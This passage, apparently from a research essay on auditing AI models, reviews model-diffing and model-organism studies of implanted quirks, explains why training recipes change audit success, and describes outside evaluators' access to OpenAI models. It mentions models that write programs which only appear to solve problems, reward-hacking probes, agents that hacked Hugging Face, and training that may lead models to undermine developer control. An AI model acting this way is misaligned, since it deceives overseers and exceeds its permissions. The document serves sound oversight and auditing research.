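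Success in these tests depends both on how visible a behaviour is inside a model and on how well the agent uses what it finds. One behaviour was writing programs that only appear to solve impossible problems. The autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. The models may also have differed in how strongly they showed their behaviours, which would affect any auditor. The benchmark therefore shows that an audit's outcome depends on how researchers trained the model, but there are several possible reasons for this.

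### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found one reason why some model organisms are easy to audit. They used model diffing, which means comparing a model's internals with those of a related reference model. They ran a model from before fine-tuning and its fine-tuned version on the same 10,000 ordinary texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

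δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

Here h is the list of activations in the middle layer. The researchers translated δ into words. They also added δ to the model's activations as it generated text, which exaggerated whatever the fine-tuning had changed. For one model, which had started to express a love of cats after training only on number sequences, the translation of δ included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

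An AI agent with this information and five questions to the models identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the model organisms. An agent without the information identified it for 39%, even with fifty questions. The study covered 33 model organisms based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

The traces seem to come from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a constant push towards baking lowers the loss on all of them. To test this, the researchers replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along δ with its value from before fine-tuning. For example, if δ points along the first of two values, and the activations are (1, 5) before fine-tuning and (3, 6) after it, the result is (1, 6). The replacement made all three models in the test worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts, and two of them better at predicting ordinary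 text.

The traces therefore reflect the narrow recipe more than the behaviour itself. Broad fine-tuning, such as the training that turns a model into a chat assistant, left little or no trace. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened the traces considerably, although in one model it also weakened the false facts the researchers wanted to implant. Developers usually train deployed models on many topics, so audits of narrowly trained model organisms probably succeed more often than audits of deployed models would. Minder and colleagues warn against treating such organisms as realistic stand-ins for models trained more broadly.

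### Three quirks and seven training methods

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) measures how much the success of interpretability methods depends on how researchers train a model organism. The researchers trained two small language models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in conversations about the military. They used seven training methods for each quirk and base model, which produced 42 of the study's 61 models. The others repeat some of the training with different data or with the same data in a different order.

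One method, integrated training, imitates how a quirk might arise during normal development. The researchers worked the quirk into the answer pairs for the DPO stage of OLMo's original post-training and reran that stage. The other six methods add the quirk to a finished model, using DPO, example conversations or descriptive documents, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data.

A model that shows its quirk more often might be easier to audit for that reason alone. The researchers therefore adjusted training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The table gives the share of the OLMo models' answers that showed the quirk on prompts about the relevant topic.

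| Quirk | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False facts about cakes | 3.2% | 23.4–30.6% |
| Preference for Italian food | 3.0% | 9.2–14.5% |
| Mentioning submarines | 20.7% | 74.9–80.5% |

The last row omits two models trained on documents, which Szablewski and colleagues left out of the main results because an AI investigator could often guess the quirk from the models' ordinary answers. The quirks almost never appeared on prompts about other topics in any of the models in the main results.

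In the main tests, all four interpretability methods compared a model's activations with those of an earlier version. The researchers asked activation oracles questions about the differences. Steering exaggerated the differences, as in the study by Minder and colleagues, and an AI investigator then tried to guess the quirk from the resulting text. The logit lens and a newer variant, the Jacobian lens, turned the differences into words, and the researchers measured how many were related to the quirk.

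The results depended heavily on the training method. With activation oracles, the investigator identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases on average, but in only 10.8% for models with integrated training. Integrated training gave the lowest or second-lowest scores with both oracles and steering for every quirk and both base models. The other training methods had no consistent ranking. The same method could make one quirk easy to find and another hard, and the order sometimes changed with the base model.

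The order of the training data mattered much less. The researchers trained the cake models with three different orders, and each training method's scores barely changed in almost all cases, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences between methods. But the cake quirk was generally hard to find, which left little room for the scores to vary, and the researchers did not repeat the test with an easier quirk.

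When the researchers trained the submarine models on newly written synthetic examples instead of data adapted from existing sources, the quirk was generally harder to find, although the models showed it about as often.

Diluting the training data with an equal amount of unrelated data had mixed effects. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo models, it made the quirk clearly harder to find in two, clearly easier in two and about as easy in four. Minder and colleagues had reported that dilution reliably reduced the traces. One possible reason for the conflict is that Szablewski and colleagues kept the quirk's strength roughly constant, while dilution in the earlier study sometimes weakened the implanted facts along with the traces.

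The effect of distillation was more consistent. The researchers trained 96 students, most of them on the outputs of the models described above, and each student's base model differed from its teacher's. With activation oracles, the investigator identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases for the models described above and 16.3% for their students. The average fell for every quirk and both base models, by between 5 and 55 percentage points. The researchers suggest that students don't pick up the unnatural style of the original training data because they learn the quirk from their teachers' ordinary answers. A success rate measured on the teacher can therefore be far too high for the student, even if both show the quirk equally often.

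Activation oracles and the logit lens also generally did worse without a reference model. For Italian food, the oracle scores differed greatly between training methods when a reference model was available, but were about the same without one. How much the recipe affects an audit can therefore depend on whether the auditor has a reference model. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many of the most advanced deployed models have no natural one.

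None of this shows that the quirks work by different algorithms. The same algorithm could produce a weaker or more widely spread signal, which would be harder to read, much as Sager and colleagues' networks ran one general method on more or fewer neurons. Equal rates do not guarantee equal behaviour either, since two models could each favour Italian food in 12% of their answers but on different prompts. Whatever the explanation, the practical problem for an auditor is that the method misses the behaviour.

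The study used models with only about a billion parameters and changed their training only after pretraining. The 70-billion-parameter models of Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the dependence on training is not limited to small models, but those models were not matched on how strongly they showed each behaviour. The two studies provide evidence about training objectives and data. Neither compared optimizers, so they can't show whether a switch from AdamW to Muon would change what an auditor finds.

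### What outside assessors can see

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models through their inputs and outputs. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluator, remote access to two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and to the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) for a test. OpenAI also provided a set-up guide and answers to a questionnaire. METR's list of what it received includes neither activations nor a description of the training recipe (METR, 2026).

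Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model is not enough. Its main example is an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will examine its models from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Depending on the assessment, their access can include source code, training data and checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in training), according to the company's description quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

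Apollo Research will examine whether training encouraged models to undermine their developers' control, and OpenAI plans to provide the relevant training data and records of interventions during training. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months on the work. This access could give assessors a much better view of the recipe than METR had in June. Although the assessment has a different purpose, the records could also help an interpretability researcher decide which earlier findings to recheck.

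Goodfire has the clearest interpretability role. Its researchers will analyse the models' internals to monitor and debug training runs, so they may be able to notice when a change of recipe breaks a probe. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire plans to publish some. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December. Transluce's staff can read raw chains of thought, transcripts from earlier training runs and written arguments that a model is safe. The terms do not mention activations, optimizer settings or rechecking interpretability tools after the recipe changes. Transluce can report which requests for further access OpenAI refused, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI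 uses only internally. If OpenAI first uses a new recipe in one of those models, the public may not learn how it affected the tests.

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had promised.

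Public documents can reveal even less about a recipe. A system card is a developer's description of a model's training, abilities and risks. OpenAI's system card for two older models, o3 and o4-mini, named only broad sources of training data, such as public websites, business partners and users. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scored the company 0 on disclosing how it acquired the data. Readers could not have told from this description whether the data had changed since an earlier model.

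### Precautions and their costs

Recording changes to the recipe takes a developer little work, because the training code and its settings already contain most of the information. A useful record would cover the data, the training objective, the optimizer, the regularizers and any earlier model the new one was built from or learned from. Companies have commercial reasons to keep these details secret, but they can show them to auditors in confidence. The record can't show whether a change affected the model's mechanisms, but an auditor can use it to decide which earlier results to recheck.

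Keeping reference checkpoints also costs little compared with training. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes. Even a fairly distant reference can help. When Minder and colleagues compared fine-tuned chat models with base models from before chat training, their agent did about as well as it had with a closer reference. But a comparison can only reveal what changed between two versions, so it may miss harmful behaviour that was already present in the earlier one. Developers should therefore keep checkpoints from several stages, and decide to do so before training starts, because recreating a deleted checkpoint could mean repeating much of an expensive run.

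Revalidating a tool after a change takes more work, because someone has to collect examples with known answers. For a reward-hacking probe, these would be transcripts of the new model cheating and not cheating. If the probe catches 90% of cheating, an estimate from 100 examples of cheating would typically be off by about 3 percentage points. That is accurate enough to show that a probe has stopped working, and it takes much less work than certifying a mechanism, which can require thousands of interventions. A quick check may be enough after light fine-tuning, but a new pretraining run or distillation calls for a fuller one. There is no direct evidence yet on how much checking a change of optimizer requires, but testing the tool on 100 examples would take little effort and help to find out.

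This works only for behaviours that the auditor has examples of. For other behaviours, researchers can train a copy of the deployed model to have a known behaviour and check whether the tool finds it. The copy shares the deployed model's pretraining, which removes one source of error. But the extra training is itself narrow fine-tuning, so it may leave the kind of trace that makes model organisms too easy to audit.

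The timing of assessments also matters, since a developer may change the recipe several times between releases. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed published reports at least every quarter. This would cost more than a visit of a few weeks, but assessors would be more likely to notice when a tool stops working.

Testing a tool on several recipes requires the most work at the start. Szablewski and colleagues trained 157 models, including the students. But both they and Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, so others can test new tools without repeating the training. Testing on several recipes gives a range of success rates instead of a single figure. For the 70-billion-parameter models, the highest and lowest rates were 51.3% and 22.2%. With these as values of d in the formula above, a clean result would lower a 20% chance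 of hidden behaviour to 11% and 16% respectively. Both success rates are generous, because the agent could make ten guesses without penalty for wrong ones. An auditor who does not know which training method the deployed model most resembles should report the whole range.

Researchers could extend these collections to cover training choices made for speed by training the same quirk into models with AdamW and with Muon. They would need to match how often the models show the quirk and repeat the training with several random seeds. This would directly test whether the choice of fine-tuning optimizer affects what an auditor can find, and it would take much less compute than pretraining a large model twice.
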